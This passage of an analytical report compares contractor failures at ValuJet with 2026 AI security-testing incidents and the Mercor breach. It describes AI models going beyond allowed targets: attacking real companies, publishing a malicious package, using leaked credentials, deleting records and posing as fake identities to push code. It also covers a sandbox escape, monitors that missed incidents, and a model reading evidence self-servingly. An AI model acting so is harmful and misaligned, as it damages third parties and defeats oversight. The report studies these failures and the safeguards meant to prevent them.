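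The work was also late. One mechanic, who said he and his colleagues had been working 12-hour shifts seven days a week, signed the card for one jet on May 5, although the work had been due on April 24. SabreTech owed ValuJet $2,500 for each day it delivered a jet late, but the contract set no penalty for a missing cap. Unlike the thoroughness of cleaning, a cap is easy to specify and see, so ValuJet could have found the problem by opening a box.

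One mechanic took three of the boxes to the shipping area without telling anyone there what they contained. A few days later, a manager told the staff to clear the floor because a potential customer was due to inspect the building. A stock clerk offered to send the boxes to ValuJet in Atlanta and took the manager's reply as permission. The generators carried green tags, which meant "repairable" at SabreTech, but the clerk thought they meant "empty". He had a colleague write "Oxy Canisters" and "Empty" on the shipping ticket. ValuJet had trained its loaders to refuse dangerous cargo, but the ticket gave them no clear reason to refuse these boxes. They put the boxes in the hold with some aircraft tires.

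SabreTech itself relied heavily on outside labor. Of the 587 people who worked on the three jets, 75 percent came from other companies, mainly six firms that supplied temporary workers. About 36 percent of these workers had a mechanic's license, compared with 66 percent of SabreTech's own employees. SabreTech also had no consistent way to brief a new shift, although 72 people had recorded time on the generator job. This looks like the disorganization that Quinlan and Bohle described. But the NTSB did not blame the use of temporary workers in any of its 47 findings, and it did not identify who employed the mechanics who signed the cards. The case is better evidence about the boundary between ValuJet and SabreTech than about temporary workers.

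### The airline and the regulator

ValuJet checked SabreTech's work in some of the standard ways, including audits and on-site representatives. An audit in February 1996 found, among other faults, that SabreTech kept poor records of scrapped parts. ValuJet asked for a written reply within 30 days and had still not received one when the plane crashed three months later. The next audit was not due until 1998.

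ValuJet had three representatives watching SabreTech's work on the jets, but two of them were themselves contractors, and the agreement with SabreTech barred all three from supervising SabreTech's workers. One representative said that in April he noticed generators without caps. He did not mention the missing caps to SabreTech's staff, but he said he told them that the generators were dangerous and asked them to move a box of them. By his account, getting the box moved took more than three weeks and several requests, and he never learned where it went. The SabreTech staff he named denied that he had spoken to them.

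ValuJet's own instructions were also incomplete. The aircraft manufacturer's manual instructed mechanics to set off old generators before disposing of them, but ValuJet's card left out the step on storage and disposal. Alaska Airlines' card for the same job included it. The NTSB concluded that SabreTech's mechanics would have been more likely to set off the generators if the card had included that instruction. ValuJet had also taught its own loaders to recognize hazardous materials but had not offered that training to SabreTech, whose staff packed the boxes.

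The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) inspected ValuJet's maintenance 1,471 times between October 1993 and the crash. But the inspector responsible for overseeing the airline's maintenance never completed an inspection of SabreTech. He started one in 1996 but left after a few hours to deal with another contractor. The FAA began a special investigation of ValuJet that February, partly because the airline was growing so fast, but by the time of the crash, inspectors on that investigation had not visited any of the contractors that did ValuJet's major overhauls.

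A different FAA inspector oversaw SabreTech and visited often, but he also oversaw 30 other companies. The FAA later found that its database did not necessarily link a fault at a repair company to the airline whose planes the company was repairing. The inspector overseeing an airline could therefore miss faults that a colleague had found at its contractor.

The FAA had also let the plane fly without a smoke detector or fire extinguisher in its hold. The hold's design relied on a fire running out of oxygen, but oxygen generators supply their own. The NTSB had recommended both devices for such holds in 1988, and it concluded that the plane would probably not have crashed if the FAA had required them. As at Pasadena, a second safeguard could have prevented the disaster after the first had failed.

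The NTSB named SabreTech's packing, ValuJet's poor oversight and the FAA's failure to require fire protection as the probable causes. Its chairman, Jim Hall, described "failure up and down the line", according to the journalist Lopez. We cannot tell from one crash whether contractors make such mistakes more often than an airline's own mechanics. The NTSB had recently found a false maintenance record at another airline, Tower Air. ValuJet's own staff might also have signed for caps that were missing if they had faced the same deadline, but they would have worked under ValuJet's managers, and the FAA would have been more likely to inspect them.

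After the crash, the FAA required airlines to audit contractors before using them for major maintenance and to keep checking their work. It also told its own inspectors to visit these contractors, but officials said one visit would be enough. The NTSB considered this inadequate and recommended that the FAA monitor maintenance done by contractors as closely as maintenance done by the airlines themselves.

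## The 2026 security tests that reached real companies' systems

In 2026, AI models from four developers broke into real companies' systems during security tests that the contractor Irregular was running. Some intrusions went unnoticed for months. Two companies shared the work and either could have caught the mistake, as with ValuJet's oxygen generators. Anthropic has published the most about the incidents, so its tests show most clearly how the work was divided.

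### How a pre-release hacking test works

Developers often use a capture-the-flag exercise, which human security specialists also train with, to measure how well an unreleased model can hack. The tester sets up a network of computers for a made-up company and hides secret text, the "flag", on one of them. The model starts on another computer and has to get to the flag. It works alone, one command at a time, often for hours.

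Irregular builds and runs such tests for several developers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that outside testers offer a wider range of scenarios than the company could build alone. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test that measures whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a production database, which holds the live data a business runs on. Before a release, Irregular usually runs thousands of simulations on the new model and at least one other for comparison, and it typically has 48 to 72 hours to do so.

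Released models come with classifiers, programs that check what goes into and out of a model and block prohibited activity such as writing malware. Testers switch these off to learn what the model could do for someone who got around them. The Anthropic models in Irregular's tests still had their safety training, which is supposed to make a model behave well without a classifier. With the classifiers off, protecting outsiders depended mainly on that training and on the barriers around the test environment.

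### What the models reached

Computers in Irregular's test environment were connected to the open internet. But Anthropic's prompt told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and OpenAI reports that its models were also told they had no internet access.

Irregular had also given one fictional target a name that matched a real web domain. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a few the model attacked the real company's site instead. Meta described the same name match and said Irregular had wrongly allowed internet access, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

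| Developer and model | When in 2026 | What the model reached | When the developer learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Third parties' systems | August |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | April to July | One company's credentials and production database | July |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | April to July | A security company's live database | July |
| Anthropic, internal research model | April to July | One company's web application and cloud account | July |
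| Google, Gemini | May | Protected systems at three companies | Late July |
| OpenAI, model not named | Not stated | One company's website and its data | July 29 |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Not stated | One company's internal systems | Late July |

The Opus 4.7 incident consisted of four runs of the same test, all against the company with the matching name. In July, Anthropic reported that the model had extracted credentials and reached several hundred rows of production data. In September, Anthropic added that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

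Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers use. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One of these systems leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter that company's database.

Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's tests reached three companies in May. Google said that Gemini stopped in each case after identifying the target as a real company. Meta's model went further and changed its target's internal systems, according to a person quoted in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*.

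The rows of the table can't be added up to get the number of victims. Irregular says that different models attacked the domain with the matching name, so two developers may have reported intrusions into the same company. It has not published a total.

No one involved in the tests reported the incidents. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of one of its own test environments, which prompted Anthropic to search its old transcripts (the records of what a model did in each run). Anthropic started on July 23, stopped all its hacking tests the same day and found three incidents by July 24. It told Irregular and began contacting the affected organizations on July 27, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. By then, at least three months had passed since the earliest incident. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of the month had not noticed anything.

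Four competing developers shared one contractor, Irregular, so its mistake exposed all of them, but once one developer had found the mistake, Irregular could warn the others within days. These warnings did not always lead to public disclosure. Google knew about the intrusions at the end of July and judged that it did not need to disclose them, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed them on September 18, when The Wall Street Journal reported them.

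### Who was meant to check what

Irregular built the environment and chose the fictional names. Anthropic wrote the prompt that described the environment to its models. The prompt did not match the actual connection, which Anthropic blames on a misunderstanding between the two companies.

Sabin reports that a source told Axios that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards, and that these tests typically had internet access. If so, Irregular's engineers may have set up the environment with internet access as usual, while Anthropic's staff wrote a prompt for one without it. But Anthropic calls the open connection a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. The published accounts leave it unclear whether someone at Irregular opened the connection by mistake or nobody realized it should have been closed.

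Either way, Anthropic depended on a barrier that another company controlled, much as the Fish crew at Pasadena depended on Phillips operators to close and lock a valve. Several other checks could have caught the problem.

| Check | Company in a position to make it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Does the fictional name belong to anyone? | Irregular | Its background check missed the real domain |
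| Is the internet connection closed? | Irregular and Anthropic | Neither verified this carefully before testing |
| Does the prompt say which systems are off limits? | Anthropic | The prompt set no limits on where to look for the flag |
| Is a run going wrong now? | Irregular and Anthropic | Neither had live monitoring that caught it |
| Did an earlier run go wrong? | Irregular and Anthropic | Neither reviewed transcripts or network logs thoroughly enough |

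Anthropic had begun a company-wide effort to harden its security in early April, and moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. Unauthorized users also got access to its Claude Mythos Preview model that month. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the effort overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". BP made a similar omission when it left the contract workers who died at Texas City out of its own injury rate.

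Irregular's working conditions made review difficult too. The intrusions usually came late in a simulation, often after hundreds of steps, and the affected Anthropic runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. A 34-hour run leaves at most 14 hours of a 48-hour assignment. Irregular doesn't say who sets the deadline, but outside testers in general are under pressure, which Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) attributes to the pace of AI development and the rising cost of computing.

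Ordinary security monitoring also works badly on these tests because it looks for signs of hacking, and a model in a capture-the-flag exercise is supposed to hack. Irregular's reviewers therefore had to find a few attacks on other systems among a very large number of attacks on the intended target.

### How many transcripts a reviewer would have to read

Before July, Anthropic's standard practice was to run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after a test. Its own figures can be used to estimate how likely that was to work. The first search covered 141,006 runs, of which six were affected, or about one in 23,500. If a share *p* of runs is affected and a reviewer reads *n* runs at random, then

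chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A sample of 1,000 runs has about a 4 percent chance of including at least one affected run. For a 95 percent chance, a reviewer would need about 70,000 runs from an endless stream with the same rate, which would take almost six years at 1,000 a month. A fixed set requires fewer, because each harmless transcript the reviewer rules out makes the next one slightly more likely to be affected. Drawing from Anthropic's 141,006 without repeats, a reviewer would need about 55,400, or 39 percent of them.

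These figures are rough. The 141,006 runs were all the runs in which Anthropic thought its models could have reached the internet, so the rate within Irregular's environment alone was probably higher. Irregular reports a rate of fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, which is consistent with Anthropic's rate but covers a different set of tests.

Four of the six affected runs attacked the same company. This clustering doesn't change the chance of finding at least one of the six, but it matters to anyone who wants to find every victim. The Mythos 5 incident was a single run, so a reviewer would have to read 95 percent of the set, about 134,000 transcripts, for a 95 percent chance of finding it.

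The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognizes an affected run, and this one was easy to misread. Anthropic later tested new automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model repeatedly described the environment as a simulation in its reasoning, and the monitors treated that description as correct.

Anthropic's July search missed a group of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, the research organization Anthropic had asked to investigate, and the January incident was among them. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million with such signs. Anthropic found no further cases as serious as the first four.

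The attacks were rare, but a much easier check could have revealed the open connection before the first run. Anyone could have tried to load a public web page from inside the environment. Process safety inspections at refineries work the same way.

### The dispute over the cause

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.) It argued that its models had been wrong about where they were but had otherwise done what the exercise asked. In September it withdrew much of that defense. It now thinks the models also misbehaved by interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue and by pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

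The evidence for the first fault comes mainly from the Mythos 5 run. Anthropic's researchers took the computer output the model had received and showed it piece by piece to fresh copies of the model. The copies classified 79 percent of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly identified the evidence as real in only about 1 percent of its actions.

To study the second fault, the researchers replayed parts of the run and added stronger evidence that the internet was real just before the model committed to publishing the malicious package. The model acknowledged this possibility in 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it went ahead about 45 percent of the time with or without the added evidence. Telling the model explicitly that the system was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, though in 22 percent of those replays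 it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. It was much less likely to continue in replays with clues that nobody had authorized the attack. The internal research model stopped on its own after identifying its target as real. Anthropic had presented this in July as an encouraging sign, but the model carried on in most replays.

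Replays can't reproduce the original conditions exactly, and Anthropic used other models to grade many of the results. But the company's revised account made its own product look worse, which is a reason to take the revision seriously.

The revision does not clear Irregular of responsibility, because Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the environment had been sealed as intended. A closed connection would have prevented the intrusions however badly the models behaved. Even with the connection open, most of the damage would have been avoided if the models had reliably stopped when they reached real targets.

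Irregular says the later disclosures stem from "the same underlying issue" as Anthropic's first one, and traces that issue to a single test scenario. The company thinks the incidents reveal little about any particular model, because the real site lacked common protections and most leading models could have broken into it. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, emphasized the models' behavior more in The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, saying that they made Irregular's error worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways.

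Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents came from a different scenario, and only one of those scenarios involved the name that matched a real domain. The single-scenario account may be right about that name, but it can't explain all three incidents. They all involved an open internet connection, so better names would have prevented only some of the intrusions.

In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, security specialists criticized Irregular's post. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, pointed out that a shared cause does not turn several incidents into one. He also found three explanations for the matching name: human oversight, a domain too obscure to notice, and the possibility that someone had registered the domain after Irregular designed the test. Irregular's plan to keep rechecking names is aimed at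 the third. More broadly, Woodward objected that the post gave no dates, named no one responsible for each fix and set no criteria for judging success, so outsiders couldn't check any of it.

Some of the criticism is less fair. Irregular wrote that manual review was insufficient but still necessary. The Record sees a possible contradiction between calling it insufficient and promising more of it, but an insufficient check can still be needed. The Record also reports that the post left out whether Irregular's victims had been notified, but the published text includes this information.

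An independent investigation could settle some of these questions. Anthropic announced in September that it had signed an agreement giving METR access to employees and to the transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may share confidential information with METR. The initial eight-week term should have ended in November unless the two sides extended it. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026.

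### Anthropic's requirements for test partners

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models after the incidents. At the end of August it announced that the tests had resumed under practices that it had asked its partners to commit to. The practices cover every organization that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards and apply in full to partners that use their own test environments.

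1. Tests should run by default in a hardened sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. The only outside connection should be to the model, and the keys for that connection should stay outside the sandbox.
2. Partners should verify this setup before every evaluation. This would probably have exposed the fault at Irregular.
3. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the partner to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its permitted targets. This keeps realistic tests possible, but it depends on monitoring that failed to catch the earlier incidents.
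4. Before the real test, partners should have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by examining its configuration and then by trying to escape. People should supervise closely, and there should be no internet access. This guards against a model breaking out, which no model had needed to do at Irregular.
5. Partners should confirm that the exercise has a solution. In two of Anthropic's incidents, the model turned to real systems after failing to reach the simulated target.
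6. Every prompt should state which targets, actions and networks are in and out of scope. It should give boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"), since a claim may turn out to be false.
7. Partners should continuously monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If a run goes out of scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise.

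The first two requirements are the strongest because they do not rely on the model's judgment. The sixth is weaker than it looks. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when it had just read a reminder of the scope, but only 40 percent of the time three steps after the reminder. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The researchers did not test an instruction at the start of a run, but such an instruction might well lose its effect because these runs lasted hundreds of steps or more.

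Unlike the 1992 petrochemical rule, the list does not call for periodic evaluations of contractors or require them to report hazards, though Anthropic has separately promised "more rigorous assurance work" with its vendors. OpenAI said it would set up clearer processes for reporting and escalating incidents. The list also does not address turnaround times, so a partner with 48 hours now has to fit in several more checks.

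Irregular went further than Anthropic asked. It cut off all internet access for the models it tests and does not plan to restore it until it has a new way to contain them, according to a source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Irregular warns that tests without internet access are less realistic, because real attackers use the internet. Such tests could lead a developer to underestimate what its model can do.

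### Failures in tests that Irregular did not run

OpenAI's July incident involved no outside tester. OpenAI says it was running an internal evaluation with its classifiers off. The environment was much more tightly sealed than Irregular's, and models could reach the outside only through a tool for installing software. They got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in that tool. They then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, and took the test's solutions.

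The intrusion lasted about five days, according to Willison (2026), and Hugging Face published its first account five days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible. OpenAI directly controlled the test environment but still did not prevent the attack. In a separate case, outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's models had spent weeks during training exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis.

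The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave models internet access in tests that began on July 25, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It found 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet in 122 attempts at two exercises. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The 19 actions came from a few connected patterns of behavior, so they don't mean that 19 of the 122 attempts went wrong.

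In the most serious case, Mythos 5 created false identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the institute knows of no resulting harm. The prompt named the permitted networks and some off-limits systems but did not explain how the models could use the internet, which is further evidence that a partial statement of scope is not enough.

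The institute noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the tests began, and contained the activity within about an hour. Irregular and its customers took months. The institute may have had better monitoring, or its models may have been more conspicuous. It was slower to tell the developers, and OpenAI heard on August 3.

These cases show that developers and public bodies can make serious mistakes in their own test environments. They can't show whether contractors make more of them, because nobody has published how many comparable tests each kind of organization runs. Anthropic's records come closest to a comparison within one company. Its scan of 481 million transcripts included many internal evaluations and training runs, but all four serious incidents came from environments that Irregular had built.

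This comparison is unfair to outsourcing because Irregular ran hacking exercises with the classifiers off, whereas many of the other transcripts came from ordinary tasks in which a model had no reason to attack anyone. A review of Anthropic's recent internal tests also found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although none led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

### Outside evaluators inside the company

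On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access" to the company. METR's staff work in Anthropic's offices and examine the company itself, whereas Irregular tested models in its own environment and knew little about what Anthropic was doing. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

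Six METR employees have company laptops and tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It can't block METR's reports but can require it to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

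This is an improvement on earlier terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed Anthropic's August report. The reviewers saw only that report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it made no redactions.

Greater access has so far led to more redaction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI speeds up the company's research, states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. For that report, it had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories announced in October. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had been made, but readers have to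 take much of the reasoning on trust.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing supervisors inside large banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, which a bank can't do to its regulator.

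METR cannot order Anthropic to stop a test or delay a release, but outside reviewers without such powers can still be useful if they find things the company has missed. In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. Anthropic also found its fourth incident involving Irregular only because it was preparing transcripts for METR to read.

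Access to Anthropic's offices would not automatically let METR see inside a contractor's test environment, where the open connection was. METR would also need access to partners such as Irregular, or Anthropic would need to inspect those partners itself.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts such testing because it is research. If the Commission rejects that argument, developers could have to answer to the Commission for tests they pay someone else to run.

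## The Mercor data breach and the unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview

AI developers share suppliers of training data, and they also share testers such as Irregular. In March 2026 hackers broke into Mercor, a data supplier that had worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Within weeks, a small group of outsiders was using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from the public because of its hacking ability. The group reportedly found the model with the help of information from the Mercor breach and got in using access that one member had through work for an Anthropic contractor.

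### What Mercor does and what it holds

Mercor recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other specialists as contract workers and pairs them with AI developers that need expert judgment to train their models. The company was founded in 2023, and its annualized revenue rose from $100 million to $500 million over six months in 2025, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

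This business gives Mercor two kinds of sensitive information. The first is material from clients' projects, such as how a developer selects data and what it tells labelers to do. Competitors could use this material to copy a training method, and people trying to get around a model's safeguards could learn from it what raters were looking for. The second is personal data about workers, including recorded job interviews, identity documents and, according to lawsuits, facial scans and screenshots of their computers.

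Clients' information can also leave a vendor through its own employees. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) describes a lawsuit in which Scale AI accused one of its former executives of downloading more than 100 confidential documents and sharing them with Mercor, his new employer. The documents allegedly included strategies for a large customer.

### How the breach reached Mercor

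The Mercor breach began when a hacking group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a program that companies use to scan software for weaknesses. This gave the group the login details of someone who maintained LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. In late March, TeamPCP used those details to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which collected passwords and access keys from the computers that installed them.

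The poisoned versions of LiteLLM were available for about 40 minutes, according to The Next Web. LiteLLM has about 97 million downloads a month, an average of roughly 90,000 every 40 minutes, so even a short attack could reach many companies. A company that waited a day before installing new versions would have avoided this attack, although waiting also delays security fixes.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor had confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. The company said it had moved quickly to contain the incident and that outside specialists were investigating. Another hacking group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have Mercor's data and published samples. Security researchers think the two groups have been working together. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about what Lapsus$ had taken.

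| Claim about the breach | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The LiteLLM attack affected Mercor | Mercor confirmed it |
| Hackers took up to four terabytes of data | Lapsus$ |
| The data included 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents | Hackers and court filings |
| The breach exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud | A worker's lawsuit |
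| The breach may have revealed clients' training methods | Press reports |

The Next Web reports that Mercor found about four terabytes had been exposed, but it attributes the detailed breakdown to court filings and the hackers. The samples appeared to include internal messages and videos of contract workers talking to Mercor's AI systems, which suggests that Lapsus$ had some real data. The samples can't confirm the total, and hackers trying to sell data have a reason to exaggerate it.

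If the figures are right, interview videos and identity documents made up almost three-quarters of the data. But a file's size is a poor guide to how much harm it can do, since the naming pattern that reportedly helped outsiders find Mythos Preview would fit on one line.

### Meta's pause and the workers' lawsuits

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely and began its own investigation. OpenAI also investigated but kept its projects running, and Google was reportedly assessing the damage. Anthropic declined to comment. None of these responses established which of each client's project files, if any, the hackers had taken.

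Lisa Gill filed the first class action on April 1, alleging that Mercor had failed to protect its data and had relied on LiteLLM without monitoring it adequately. Later that month, Bindley (2026) reported in The Wall Street Journal that at least seven such suits had been filed. Plaintiffs also allege that Mercor gave its clients data collected by monitoring workers' computers, used recorded job interviews to train AI, and trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. Mercor said it strongly disputed these "speculative claims".

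The workers may find it harder to recover than the developers that hired Mercor, which can change their passwords and rename their systems. Workers can't change their faces and would find it hard to change their Social Security numbers. They also had no say in which software Mercor installed. Mercor could have reduced their risk by deleting interview videos and identity documents once it no longer needed them.

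The breach does not seem to have done Mercor lasting commercial damage. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that the company was discussing new investment at twice its October valuation of $10 billion. Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach, but its customers still included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The talks were at an early stage and could have failed, but they suggest that the threat of losing a client may be a weak incentive for a fast-growing vendor to improve its security.

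### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. In testing, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software and written working attacks for some of them. Anthropic therefore restricted access as one of its main safeguards, giving the model only to selected organizations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had similar tools. This program, Project Glasswing, had 11 outside launch partners and about 40 other participants, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

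Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg's source, an anonymous person familiar with the matter, supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

An extract in Slashdot's post of the same title gives the person's explanation. One member of the group had permission to use Anthropic models because of contract work evaluating them. The Mercor breach had exposed details of the format Anthropic used to name other models, and the group used that format to guess where Mythos Preview was located online. The forum's members hunt for information about unreleased models, and the person said they wanted to try new ones, not cause harm. They asked Mythos Preview for things like simple websites, partly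 to avoid detection. The person also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had found no evidence that the activity had gone beyond that environment or affected its own systems. In its statement, Anthropic did not mention Mercor or say whether it had shut the group out. Bloomberg withheld the contractor's name for security reasons. Jungco (2026) noted in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that the full extent of the access was still unclear.

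The live demonstration is good evidence that the group had access, but the explanation of how it got in rests mostly on one anonymous person. According to Bloomberg, the Mercor leak only helped the group work out where to look, and the group still needed the contract worker's permission to get in. At least one later account, Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, goes further and attributes the Anthropic breach to the one at Mercor.

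*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. His reasoning is sound even if almost all of them are trustworthy. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is about 5 percent for 50 people and 86 percent for 2,000.

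But this leak reportedly came through a company that evaluated Anthropic's models, so a count of the staff at Glasswing participants might not have included the person responsible. Lindner also said that China must already have obtained the model. The ease of access makes that claim more plausible, but he offered no direct evidence.

### The risk of sharing a vendor

Mercor held information from several competing developers, so one break-in could expose them all. If four developers each used a separate vendor, and each vendor had an independent 5 percent chance of a serious breach in a given year, there would be a 19 percent chance that at least one developer was exposed and a 1 in 160,000 chance that all four were. If they instead shared one vendor with the same 5 percent risk, any breach would expose all four, so both chances would be 5 percent.

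The average number of exposed developers is the same in both cases, 0.2 a year. Sharing vendors therefore concentrates the risk without necessarily increasing it. A large vendor may be able to afford better security, and it can warn all its clients at once, as Irregular did after its own mistake. But attackers also gain more from breaking into it, which may make an attack more likely. Simultaneous breaches are also worse for the industry, because developers who all depend on the same few vendors can't easily move their work to an unaffected one.

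Using several vendors does not solve the problem if each one holds sensitive material. If five vendors each have an independent 5 percent chance of a breach in a given year, the developer has a 23 percent chance of at least one. The Mythos Preview case suggests that the risks are not fully independent. If the unnamed contractor was a different company from Mercor, information that leaked from one vendor helped people misuse access they had through another.

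LiteLLM's maintainers were not contractors to Anthropic or Meta. A host can require its vendor to report breaches and submit to inspections, but it usually has no contract with the people who write the free software the vendor uses, so it can only require the vendor to check that software.

### Ordinary controls and the evidence that they failed

Anthropic decided which organizations could use Mythos Preview, but it also depended on a vendor to keep its own workers within the rules. The Next Web describes the weakness as a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the vendor's. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, argued more broadly in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) that "access controls are a policy, not an architecture". His claim is too general, because a control doesn't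 depend on a vendor following a policy if the developer's own servers check every request against a list of approved accounts. That check still can't stop an approved worker from letting friends use an account.

One long-established security control that bears on both cases is least access, which means giving people access only to what their current task requires. If the contract worker's task did not involve Mythos Preview, this control was missing or did not work. The users had to guess the model's location, which suggests that nobody had assigned it to them. Shane Fry of RunSafe Security told eSecurity Planet that the users had reportedly got in just by changing a model name (*Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*). If so, the system accepted a general permission to use Anthropic's models without checking for permission to use this one. At Mercor, the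 amount of data that Lapsus$ claimed to have suggests that the stolen credentials gave access to many of the company's records. But LiteLLM's poisoned versions could collect many credentials at once, so no single account need have had broad access.

Companies should also close accounts quickly when a worker leaves or changes projects. The Next Web describes the person as still employed by the contractor, in which case closing former workers' accounts would not have helped. Closing the account as soon as someone misused it would have helped, but the group reportedly still had access two weeks after it first got in. Anthropic may not have known about the misuse until Bloomberg asked about it.

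Detection was difficult because the group's requests looked harmless. A monitor designed to detect hacking would not flag a request to build a website. Checking who is using a restricted model is easier than judging what they are using it for, since any account not on the approved list is a problem regardless of the requests made from it.

Separate environments limit the damage when another control fails. A vendor can keep each client's files in a different system with different passwords, and a developer can keep vendors off its own network. Anthropic found that nothing had spread beyond the vendor's environment, which suggests that the separation between the vendor and Anthropic's network worked, though Anthropic was still investigating at the time. If the group really could use other unreleased models, the models were not well separated from each other. It is not publicly known whether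 Mercor kept its clients' files apart.

Finally, audit rights let a host inspect a vendor's security and records, but they are useful only if the host exercises them, as ValuJet's unanswered audit of SabreTech showed. Neither Mercor's contracts with its clients nor Anthropic's contract with the unnamed contractor is public, so outsiders can't tell whether these developers lacked the right to inspect their vendors or had it and did not use it.

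The unauthorized use of Mythos Preview gave Anthropic reason to inspect all its outside evaluators in April, but Anthropic overlooked them in its security effort that spring. A review of the evaluators' environments might have revealed the open internet connection at Irregular in time to prevent some of the intrusions, though a review of accounts alone would not have revealed it.

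## Raters and labelers who produce training data

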